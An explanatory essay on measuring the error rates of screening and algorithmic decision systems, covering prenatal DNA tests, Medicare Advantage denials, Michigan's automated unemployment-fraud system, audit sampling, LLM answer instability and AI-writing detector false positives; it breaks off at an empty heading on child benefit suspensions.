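In January 2022 the New York Times published an investigation headlined "When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong". According to CLN, diagnostic tests confirmed only about 15 of every 100 flags on some microdeletion screens, while some manufacturers' brochures described their screens as "reliable" and "highly accurate" and offered "total confidence". Six manufacturers told the newspaper that a flag means a patient needs more testing and is not itself a diagnosis.

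ACMG objected to the word "wrong". In a letter that ACMG (2022) reproduces, its president-elect, Susan Klugman, compared the tests to mammography, where doctors expect some false positives and use follow-up tests to find them. She also wrote that patients get the tests through health professionals who follow national guidelines, "not commercial marketing materials", and that the guidelines did not recommend screening for microdeletions.

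Klugman was right that a screening test with a low predictive value can still be useful. A woman with a 15% chance of having an affected fetus may well want a diagnostic test. But the newspaper had compared the predictive values with what the companies told customers, and in 2016 ACMG had itself asked laboratories to include those values in their marketing. Klugman co-wrote both that statement and the audit. Katie Stoll, a genetic counsellor who also worked on the audit, told CLN that reports often make the condition sound certain, so patients whose diagnostic test is negative do feel that the screening result was wrong.

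In its April 2022 warning, the FDA said its staff knew of women who had ended pregnancies on the basis of a screening result alone, and of flagged fetuses that a diagnostic test later found to be healthy. The agency had not reviewed any of the tests, because it generally did not enforce its requirements for tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself. It "encouraged" developers to give accurate and complete information about their tests' performance.

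### What laboratories report now

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 audit, so the evidence on current reporting comes from individual laboratories. One of them, ARUP, says in an undated guide for doctors that its reports clearly summarise whether the result is high-risk or low-risk, and that details such as the predictive value "may be included". ARUP publishes predictive values by prior risk for the three common trisomies, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to calculate the four figures for every condition.

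Other laboratories publish a combined figure. *Performance Characteristics of a Next Generation Sequencing Based cfDNA Assay* (2025), a study of the UNITY test, highlights a predictive value of 90.8% for trisomies of non-sex chromosomes taken together. Combining conditions can hide large differences between them, as data from another large American laboratory show. *Prenatal cell‐free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidy in pregnant women* reports an overall predictive value of 87.2% among pregnancies with a confirmed outcome, with 98.1% for Down syndrome and 59.3% for Patau syndrome. A woman flagged for Patau syndrome who saw only the overall figure would think the chance of a false alarm was 13%, when it was 41%.

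Even those figures cover only 478 of the laboratory's 1,359 flags. When the researchers calculated the test's sensitivity for everyone, they counted the other 881 flags as correct.

Predictive values for the same condition can also differ widely. DiGeorge syndrome results from a microdeletion on chromosome 22, and FDA put the predictive value of a flag for it at about 30%. *Noninvasive prenatal screening (NIPS) for fetal chromosome abnormalities in a general-risk population*, which replaced the 2016 statement, cites 52.6% and suggests offering the test to all patients. That figure comes from 19 flags, 10 of them correct, so chance alone leaves a range of about 32% to 73%. The study also included fetuses with structural anomalies, which probably raised the prevalence. In *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74*, Rink, Dugoff and Kuller (2025) advise against routine screening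 of the general population for any microdeletion. A laboratory that publishes a predictive value should therefore state which patients and how many flags the figure is based on.

ProPublica's *They trusted their prenatal test* reports that companies say doctors are responsible for explaining the tests' limits. Doctors are better placed to consider a patient's age and history, but they cannot explain a predictive value that the laboratory has not supplied.

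### Figures for each finding, before anyone buys

A deployer whose system looks for several kinds of wrongdoing can hide a bad component in the same way. Suppose 10,000 of the benefits agency's 20,000 flags are for undeclared earnings, of which 3,900 are correct, and the other 10,000 are for false identities, of which 100 are correct. The overall predictive value is still 20%, but it is 39% for earnings and 1% for identities. An official who knew only the overall figure would think an identity flag 20 times as reliable as it is. A mandate should therefore require separate figures for each kind of wrongdoing.

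ACMG wanted the figures in marketing materials because a pregnant woman can decline the test, or decline the part that looks for microdeletions. If she first sees the predictive value with her result, it is too late to avoid a false alarm. A benefit claimant usually has no such choice, so the comparable time for disclosure is when the agency decides whether to buy the software or switch it on. Geneticists can estimate a predictive value in advance because they know how common Down syndrome is at each maternal age. An agency rarely knows as much about how common fraud is, so it would have to run a pilot first.

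In 2019 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against three companies that advertised 99% detection rates for prenatal blood tests. ASA's *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing (NIPT)* explains that the figures were accurate, but that customers were likely to read them as the chance that a flagged fetus had the condition. A systematic review had found that this chance, known as the predictive value, was 82% for Down syndrome, 37% for Edwards syndrome and 49% for Patau syndrome.

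One of the companies, The Birth Company, told the ASA that it had left out the predictive value because it varies from patient to patient, while the detection rate applies to everyone. Predictive value does vary between patients, but ARUP's table shows that a laboratory can publish a range of values by risk. The company's website had also said that a high-risk result meant a risk above 99%, although the company put the test's predictive value at 80.9%.

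After the rulings, CAP, the committee that writes the UK's advertising rules, issued an *Enforcement Notice* requiring all sellers to stop quoting a detection rate unless they put a robust predictive value beside it and explained both. A company that used its own studies had to study women representative of the general population, so it could not raise the figure by testing mostly high-risk patients. Sellers had until 17 February 2020 to comply, after which CAP could refer those who refused to a legal enforcement body or their professional regulator.

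### What a norm achieves without enforcement

ACMG's statement gave the auditors a standard to measure companies against, and they published a table with a green or red dot for each company and recommendation. An obstetrician in Los Angeles told Reuters that her colleagues would use the table to choose a laboratory (Carroll). The statement may also have persuaded companies to report the fetal fraction, which ACMG said in 2016 they did not do uniformly, but there was no earlier audit to compare with. Companies could still sell the test if they left out a predictive value.

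Customers who sue afterwards face a slow and uncertain process. Buyers of tests from Natera, one of the companies, alleged that its marketing and website omitted important information about reliability. Courthouse News' *Class action over prenatal tests with false positives gets trimmed by court* reports that a judge dismissed several claims because the plaintiffs had not specified the misleading information they relied on. Specifying it is hard when the complaint is about a missing number. According to the settlement website, *In re Natera Prenatal Testing Litigation*, Natera denied wrongdoing and settled for $8.25 million, and the court approved the settlement in September 2026 without deciding who was right.

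The British rule is enforced, but it requires less than ACMG asked for. It applies only to advertising, and a clinic can comply by quoting no figures at all. A bill in the New York State Legislature's 2025–2026 session would give patients a warning about false positives and a summary of approved tests' known performance "when available". Under that wording, a laboratory could still sell a test whose performance nobody had measured.

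## How a deployer can find out which of its decisions were wrong

A doctor can check a positive prenatal screening result by examining the fetus's own chromosomes. A benefits agency has no test that decisive for fraud, which depends on what a claimant knew and intended as well as on what she earned. To count its errors, the agency needs a reference standard, which is a better but more expensive way of deciding whether a finding was right. It also has to choose which cases to check, and a bad choice can make the count wrong even when every check is correct.

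### Appeals, later events and re-review

Appeals are the easiest way to find wrong decisions because somebody has already reconsidered the case, often with new documents. But they miss every decision that nobody contests, and they reveal almost nothing about false negatives, since a fraudster whom the system cleared has no reason to appeal.

A deployer can also check its decisions against what happens later. Mammography clinics count the cancers that appear within a year, and ProPublica counted new arrests within two years of a COMPAS score. A benefits agency could wait for employers' tax records. But a decision can prevent the event that would have tested it. If an insurer refuses to pay for a stay in a nursing facility and the patient goes home, nobody learns how she would have recovered with the stay.

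In a full re-review, a trained official examines the case from the beginning, asks for missing documents and speaks to the claimant. This can settle far more cases, but only if the official doesn't know what the system decided. If the agency's reviewers saw the system's verdict and deferred to it on a quarter of the 16,000 wrong flags, they would find only 12,000 errors, and the agency would report that 60% of its flags were wrong when the true figure was 80%.

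A random audit only determines which cases to check, so it needs one of these methods to judge whether they were decided correctly. The best combination is to have people fully re-review randomly chosen cases without seeing the original verdict.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a deployer checks some findings but not others and treats the checked ones as typical. Suppose the benefits agency fully investigates all 20,000 flagged claims but only one in 100 of the cleared ones, chosen at random.

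| Claims investigated | Wrongful | Rightful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |

An analyst who used this table as it stands would calculate a sensitivity of 4,000 / 4,010, or 99.8%, when the true figure is 80%. The false positive rate would be 16,000 / 25,790, or 62%, when the true figure is 1.6%. Only the predictive value would be right, because the agency investigated every flag.

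The analyst can correct the other figures by multiplying the second row by 100, which restores the 1,000 missed claims and 979,000 rightful ones. This works because every cleared claim had the same known chance of selection. If staff had instead investigated the cleared claims that looked odd to them, the analyst would have no multiplier to use.

Court cases show how strong the selection can be. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had been resolved. Challengers won 102 of the resolved cases, or 85%, but this does not mean that 85% of all algorithmic decisions are unlawful. Challengers who had obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those who had obtained none won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court, and does not treat it as proof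 that evidence wins cases.

### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose 10% of the 20,000 claimants whom the benefits agency flags appeal, and 80% of them win. If the appeal decisions are all correct, the agency knows this much:

| Flagged claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and won | 1,600 | Yes |
| Appealed and lost | 400 | No |
| Did not appeal | 18,000 | Unknown |

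At least 1,600 flags were wrong, which is 8% of the total. At most 19,600 were wrong, which is 98%. In general, if *a* is the share of flagged people who appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed:

*a* × *r* ≤ wrong share of flags ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The share of flags that were wrong equals the reversal rate only if people who did not appeal were wrongly flagged as often as those who did. They may have been wrongly flagged less often because, as with E-Verify, people who did nothing wrong have the most reason to contest a flag. But the rate could instead be higher among those who did not appeal if many wrongly flagged claimants never contest the decision, for example because they cannot follow the letter. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, because they cannot afford lawyers, the paperwork is heavy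 and an appeal takes time away from work or caring for relatives.

An agency can also change its reversal rate without making better decisions. If it makes appeals take more work, only people with strong cases will persist, and the rate will probably rise. If it rejects every appeal, the rate falls to zero.

Reversals are still worth publishing alongside the number of appeals and flags, since they give a minimum number of errors. Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to monitor how many people challenge a system and on what grounds, because a high rate of challenges may point to a flaw.

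### Medicare Advantage denials

In Medicare Advantage, a denied request is a flag. With the 2024 rates (11.5% of denials appealed, 80.7% of appeals at least partly successful), the formula puts the share of denials that were wrong between 9% and 98%. The range can be wider for individual insurers. According to KFF, Kaiser patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals. The appeals therefore identify fewer than 1% of Kaiser's denials as wrong, and they don't show whether the 98.4% that weren't appealed were right.

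The newest figures are even less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses the 2025 data that the largest insurers published under a new federal reporting rule.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
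| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Insurers have to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the range from them. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

A high reversal rate can be a sign of a good appeals process, so the table does not necessarily show that Medicare Advantage insurers make the worst initial decisions. KFF cites another possible explanation from the inspector general of the US health department. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. Insurers that expect this outside review may examine appeals more carefully and reverse more denials.

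The 80.7% figure for 2024 covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 67% figure for 2025 covers standard requests at the six largest, weighted by enrolment, so the fall is not evidence of improvement either. In both years, some reversals may have happened because the doctor supplied a document missing from the original request. Whether such a denial counts as wrong depends on whether it is judged against the file the insurer had or against what the patient was entitled to.

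Combining services hides further differences. The inspector general examined requests for care after a hospital stay at 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. But they reversed 36% of the appealed denials for those hospitals, according to the inspector general's companion report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

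Patients appealed 18% of the skilled nursing denials, and 95% of the appealed denials were reversed, so at least 17% of all the denials were reversed. The inspector general reasonably concluded from the reversal rate that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of those unappealed denials were wrong.

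The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the reports ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP cited an earlier estimate by the inspector general that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for unnecessary or unreasonable care. The estimate does not address the concern about wrongful denials, but it is a good reason to check approvals as well, because approving unnecessary care is a false negative.

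### What a random sample of denials found

The HHS Office of Inspector General had already shown how to measure wrongful denials directly. Its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample, stratified by insurer size, of the denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 250 denials of prior authorization, some of which investigators later excluded as ineligible. Medical coding experts compared each case with Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians examined the records when the answer depended on medical need.

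They estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials met Medicare's rules, or about 1,600 of the 12,273 issued that week. An earlier study by the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016. The two figures come from different years, and the older one includes refusals to pay for care already given, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap. Patients and doctors evidently appealed the denials that were most likely to be overturned.

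The number of reversals, by contrast, would have understated the errors. Insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of them on appeal, or under 6%. Counting only those reversals as errors would have given fewer than half as many errors as the audit's estimate implies.

The 13% estimate also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that every case was a denial, and the coding experts started from the rule the insurer had cited. One physician could decide that the insurer was right, but a panel of three had to agree before care was judged necessary, which probably lowered the estimate. However, Medicare officials said that insurers may apply some additional clinical criteria, so the agency might have considered some of the denials in the 13% permissible.

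### The "90% error rate"

Families of Medicare Advantage patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in the programme, over an algorithm called nH Predict. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict how long she will need care. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off payment and knew the model had a 90% error rate.

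The complaint supports the number only by alleging, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal or by administrative judges. That legal phrase means the plaintiffs believe something but do not know it firsthand. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers were right, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, so it doesn't describe these patients.

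In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the error rate but does not offer one of its own. It also notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified a class.

The nearest independent figure comes from the inspector general's 2026 review. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, processed half of the skilled nursing requests in that review, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. That makes the plaintiffs' claim about reversals plausible for this kind of care. But the figure covers naviHealth's decisions to refuse admission, not the algorithm's predictions, and it again leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

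The lawsuit may produce more evidence. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. To find the algorithm's error rate, somebody would still have to compare its predictions with clinical assessments of a random sample of patients.

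### Banned accounts

AI companies decide which of their users have broken the rules, and some publish the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. These counts are more useful than a percentage alone, because readers can use them to calculate the range of possible error rates.

Suppose a company bans a million accounts in six months, receives 50,000 appeals and restores 2,000 accounts (all invented numbers). It could say that it reversed only 0.2% of its bans, or that 96% of appeals failed. Neither figure shows that the bans were accurate. Even if the company decided every appeal correctly, any number of the 950,000 unappealed bans could be wrong, so the share of wrong bans could be anywhere from 0.2% to 95.2%.

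Even that range assumes that the company decides appeals correctly. A Medicare Advantage insurer knows that an independent reviewer will see the cases it refuses to reverse. If a company's own staff or software make the final decision on a ban, a low reversal rate may mean that the bans were right or that nobody looked closely at the appeals. Many banned users, both spammers and people the software misjudged, will open another account instead of appealing.

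The company could narrow the range by re-reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen bans. It has the account activity on file, so it would not need users to appeal or reply.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan is unusual because it re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, including those nobody had appealed. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

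If an employer's records gave earnings only for a whole quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. MiDAS would calculate that she had earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she truthfully reported no work.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer had a reason to check. If she did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could find that she had committed fraud, and in many cases no employee reviewed the finding. She then owed the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. The state collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

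Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants had sued. The unemployment agency's staff then re-examined the findings from the system's first two years. They found that 93% of an initial batch of 22,427 were wrong. The agency reported the results of the wider review in 2017.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases re-reviewed | Finding wrong | Approximate number wrong |
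|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The agency was reviewing its own work and could see the original findings. Both would normally make it less likely to find errors. A wrong finding here means the evidence did not support fraud, but some of these claimants may still have received money they were not entitled to.

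Employees were involved in every case in the second row, yet almost half the findings were wrong, so staff approval is not a reliable reference standard. The lower error rate does not prove that employees caught the software's mistakes, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with.

By 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A small audit could have exposed the problem within months of the launch. If 85% of the automated findings were wrong, a random sample of 400 would have given an estimated error rate of roughly 81% to 89%.

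### An audit of 400 flags

An audit can estimate an error rate only if it examines decisions, because an insurer can misapply sound policies. In November 2026, UnitedHealth released a review of how its insurance arm develops the medical policies that inform approvals and denials. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review found minor issues but did not evaluate how the insurer applies those policies to patients.

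The benefits agency could audit its flags in six steps.

1. It writes down the finding it is testing, such as "this claimant knowingly concealed earnings", and the evidence that would settle it. For each case, reviewers will record whether the flag was justified on the file at the time and whether it was right given everything they now know.
2. It lists every flag from the period, including those that staff later withdrew or reversed on appeal, and draws 400 at random.
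3. It removes the score, the verdict and any appeal outcome from the files and mixes in a similar number of cleared claims. Without these, reviewers would know that the system had flagged every case in front of them.
4. Two reviewers judge each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. The same rule applies whether the first reviewer sides with the claimant or the system.
5. It publishes the unresolved cases separately. If reviewers find 320 flags wrong and 60 right and cannot settle 20, the wrong share in the sample is between 80% and 85%.
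6. It corrects the errors and looks for others with the same cause. After the inspector general's sample turned up one payment claim that an insurer's software had misrouted, the insurer reported that the fault might have affected 163 more.

If reviewers settle every case and find 320 of the 400 flags wrong, the estimate is 80%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is:

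margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.039

About 76% to 84% of the flags were therefore wrong, so the agency wrongly flagged between 15,200 and 16,800 people. The range from the appeals was much wider, at 8% to 98%.

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of flags, so an agency with two million flags would also need to review only about 400. To halve the margin, it would have to review four times as many. An agency that wants equally precise figures for each of five groups needs about 400 flags from each. If a full re-review takes half a day (an invented figure), 400 cases would occupy one person for 200 working days. That is a small amount of work for an agency whose system examines a million claims.

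### Looking for missed cases

Finding the claims that the system wrongly cleared is much harder. In the example, 1,000 of the 980,000 cleared claims are wrongful, or about one in 980. A random sample of 400 cleared claims would include no wrongful claims about two-thirds of the time.

An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample of *n* cases can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

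For 400 cleared claims, the limit is 0.75%, which would be 7,350 missed claims out of 980,000. Since the system caught 4,000 wrongful claims, its sensitivity could be as low as 35%. To estimate the number of missed claims to within about a fifth, the agency would have to find nearly 100 of them by reviewing about 94,000 randomly chosen cleared claims.

The agency can do better by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. The earlier threshold table shows that the 40,000 cleared claims with the next-highest scores contain 600 of the 1,000 missed claims. A random sample of 4,000 from this group would contain about 60 missed claims, enough to estimate the group's total of 600 to within about 150.

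The other 940,000 cleared claims contain the remaining 400, and a second sample of 4,000 would find only one or two. The agency still has to take that sample, because if it looked only near the threshold, it would never discover a type of fraud that the model scores low. DWP's practice of sending staff some randomly chosen low-risk requests addresses this problem if it sends enough of them.

### Checks that need no reference standard

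A deployer can detect some errors without knowing the right answer to any case. If a system gives two opposite verdicts on the same file, one of them must be wrong. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 claims through a language model twice and the verdicts differ for 120. At least 120 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, so the error rate is at least 6%, or half the rate of disagreement. The true rate could be far higher, because the model may make the same mistake both times.

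Language models can vary in this way because they normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the answers may still change. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 500 questions based on real court cases at that setting. When they repeated a question word for word, each model sometimes gave a different answer about which side should win. The cases were difficult and newer models have replaced all three, so a deployer should run the test on the model it uses and on its own cases.

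Servers are part of the reason a model can give different answers to the same question. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a server processes requests in batches, and that batch size can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations. They sent one question to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

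Landau and colleagues recommend that government systems be able to reproduce any challenged decision, which requires the agency to keep the exact model version and inputs. The Thinking Machines experiment suggests that this is feasible for language models. But a reproducible verdict can still be arbitrary. If a model flags a claim when the file lists the rent before the wages and clears it when the order is reversed, rerunning the original file will never reveal the problem. The agency should therefore also reword a sample of files without changing the facts and report how often the verdict changes. By the same arithmetic, the error rate across both versions is at least half the disagreement rate.

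Consistent results can still be wrong, since a formula that spreads quarterly earnings over 13 weeks gives the same wrong answer every time. A better test of such a formula is to change the facts of a case and see whether the outcome changes. Stewart proposes giving people the right to do this by resubmitting their case with altered inputs, which requires no access to the model's inner workings. A Michigan claimant could have replaced the averaged earnings with her real weekly pay and seen the discrepancy disappear. Claimants who never saw the questionnaire would not have run this test either, so the agency should run it on a random sample of flagged cases.

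## Repeated screening and what a false positive costs a person

An audit of 400 flags shows how often a system's flags are wrong, but not how many people the system will eventually flag wrongly, because many systems examine the same people repeatedly. Women return for mammograms every year or two, and a student hands in dozens of essays. The consequences of a false positive also vary, from a few minutes of an official's time to two months without a benefit for a family.

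### From one test to many

Suppose a test wrongly flags someone it should clear with probability *p*. It then clears her with probability 1 − *p*, and if errors are independent, *n* tests in a row all clear her with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives:

chance of at least one false positive in *n* tests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the benefit-claims example, the agency wrongly flags 1.6% of rightful claimants. If it ran the system over the same million claims every month and the errors were independent, a rightful claimant would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. About 176,000 people would be wrongly flagged.

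But errors usually recur for the same people. If the software flags a claimant because her pay is irregular, it will probably flag her again next month. In the extreme case, the system would wrongly flag the same 16,000 people every month for a year. The agency would make 192,000 wrong flags a year and publish a false positive rate of 1.6% whether or not the errors recurred for the same people. When they do recur, the formula overstates how many people are affected and understates how often the system flags each of them. The agency can measure both only if it counts the people it wrongly flags as well as the flags.

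### Ten years of mammograms

*10-Year Risk of False-Positive Screening Mammograms and Clinical Breast Examinations* (Elmore, 1998) examined ten years of records for 2,400 women aged 40 to 69 at the start. A false positive was a result that was indeterminate or suspicious, or that led to a recommendation for more tests, in a woman whom doctors did not diagnose with breast cancer within the next year.

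In the University of Washington's *Breast cancer screening exams produce high level of false positive results* (1998), the women studied had a median of four mammograms each, and 23.8% had at least one false positive mammogram. Including physical breast examinations raised the share to 31.7%.

Half the women had four mammograms or fewer, so the risk after ten had to be estimated. Relias Media's *Mammography* puts it at 49.1%. The formula gives the same result if each mammogram has a false positive rate of about 6.5%. At the 11% that American radiologists averaged between 2007 and 2013, the risk after ten independent screens would be 69%.

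A woman's mammogram results are not independent of one another, partly because she may return to the same radiologist. The 10th and 90th percentile recall rates among American radiologists are 6.3% and 18%. Over ten screens, her chance of a false alarm would be about 48% with a radiologist at the lower rate and about 86% with one at the higher rate.

Elmore estimated that 18.6% of women without cancer would have a biopsy after ten mammograms, with a wide margin of error (9.8% to 41.2%). For every $100 spent on screening, following up false positives cost another $33.

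Newer equipment has reduced the risk somewhat. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* compared tomosynthesis with ordinary digital mammography in 903,495 people who had almost three million screens. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false positive recall was 6.7 percentage points lower with tomosynthesis when screening was annual, and 2.4 points lower when it was every two years. Screening every two years instead of annually reduced the risk more than changing the equipment did. Deployers of other systems can also protect people from false positives by examining them less often, but they will then find some true cases later.

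### AI-writing detectors

An AI-writing detector scores a text and flags it as machine-written if the score exceeds a threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, a single essay written without AI has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. A student who writes 40 such essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if errors were independent.

| False positive rate per essay | Chance of at least one in 40 essays |
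|---|---|
| 5% | 87% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.025% | 1.0% |

The false positive rate also depends on the unit of text. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*, the AI detector Turnitin has said that it wrongly flags 4% of sentences. If those errors were independent, 71% of human-written essays with 30 sentences would contain at least one flagged sentence, though Turnitin would not necessarily flag the whole essay.

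The best commercial detectors now have false positive rates well below 1% on many kinds of text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020.

| Human-written text | Passages | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 2.38% | 1.70% | 0.50% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 1.00% | 2.18% | 0.75% |
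| Blogs | 200 | 0.50% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 1.00% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Résumés | 192 | 0% | 0.13% | 0% |

A free detector called RoBERTa, which they tested on the same passages, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre.

The percentages in the table are a best case, because the researchers chose the threshold for each genre that best separated human from AI text in the same passages. The test also included no student essays. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 1,000 novel excerpts means only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, a student with 40 essays would still have an 11% chance of a false accusation.

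Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested GPTZero on essays closer to student work. They used 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. Three of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT's release, so any flag on essays from those cycles was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero flagged virtually none of those essays.

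Isley and colleagues also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. This is a large improvement on the earlier result that Bloomberg describes, in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students. But as in the Corsight facial recognition test, there may have been too few errors to reveal a difference. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. A university that also acted on the "mixed" label would flag at least as many honest students, and possibly more.

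Human reviewers also produce false positives. When admissions officers judged a sample in which about half the essays were probably AI-generated, GPTZero classified as human-written roughly a third of the essays they suspected. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-generated, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's classification. An honest applicant could therefore lose marks without learning that anyone had suspected her, even if detectors were banned.

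A university could reduce false accusations by requiring two detectors to agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The detectors agreed in wrongly flagging 5,278 pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. At least one of them must have wrongly flagged 5.5% or more on its own. Requiring agreement would reduce sensitivity less than one might expect, because AI text that one detector easily recognises tends to be easy for the other as well. But a student whose style triggers both detectors once may trigger them again, because errors that are independent between detectors may still be correlated across her essays.

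### Fixing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. The institution would then adjust each detector's threshold until the false positive rate on human text is at or below the cap, and choose the detector that catches the most AI text. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

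Without a cap on false positives, comparing detectors can be meaningless, because a score of 0.75 from one program does not mean the same as 0.75 from another. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces error rates for several freely available detectors at fixed thresholds. At 0.75, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 13.1% of human text, Binoculars flagged none, and GLTR flagged 21%. At 0.95, GLTR's rate fell to 0.05%.

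Researchers already cap the false positive rate, but often at much looser levels. *Who Writes What* fixes it at 5%, and *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports results at 1% and 5%. These rates are reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory. If errors were independent, a university that used the 5% setting would falsely accuse 87% of its honest students at least once in 40 essays.

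A better way to choose the cap is to start with the risk to a person over all the tests she will take. If *R* is the highest acceptable risk over *n* independent tests, the cap for each test is:

cap per test = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*)

To keep a student's risk of at least one false flag to 1% over 40 essays, a detector can wrongly flag at most about 0.025% of human-written essays, or one in 4,000. To show that a detector meets this limit, a university would need to test it on about 12,000 human-written essays and get no false positives. Few universities could run that test alone, so they would have to share data or treat a flag only as a reason to talk to the student.

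An overall cap can also allow a high false positive rate in one group. Suppose 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each, and the detector has a false positive rate of 5.5% for 100 of them and 0.5% for the other 900. The overall rate is 1%, but the detector would wrongly flag about 90% of the first group at least once, compared with 18% of the second. Universities should therefore apply the cap to each group separately.

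Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on the false positive rate in education, partly so that students who use AI only to correct their grammar are unlikely to be flagged. Under such a cap, more AI-written essays will go undetected. They also recommend regular audits, because language models and the tools for disguising their output keep changing.

### The child benefit suspensions

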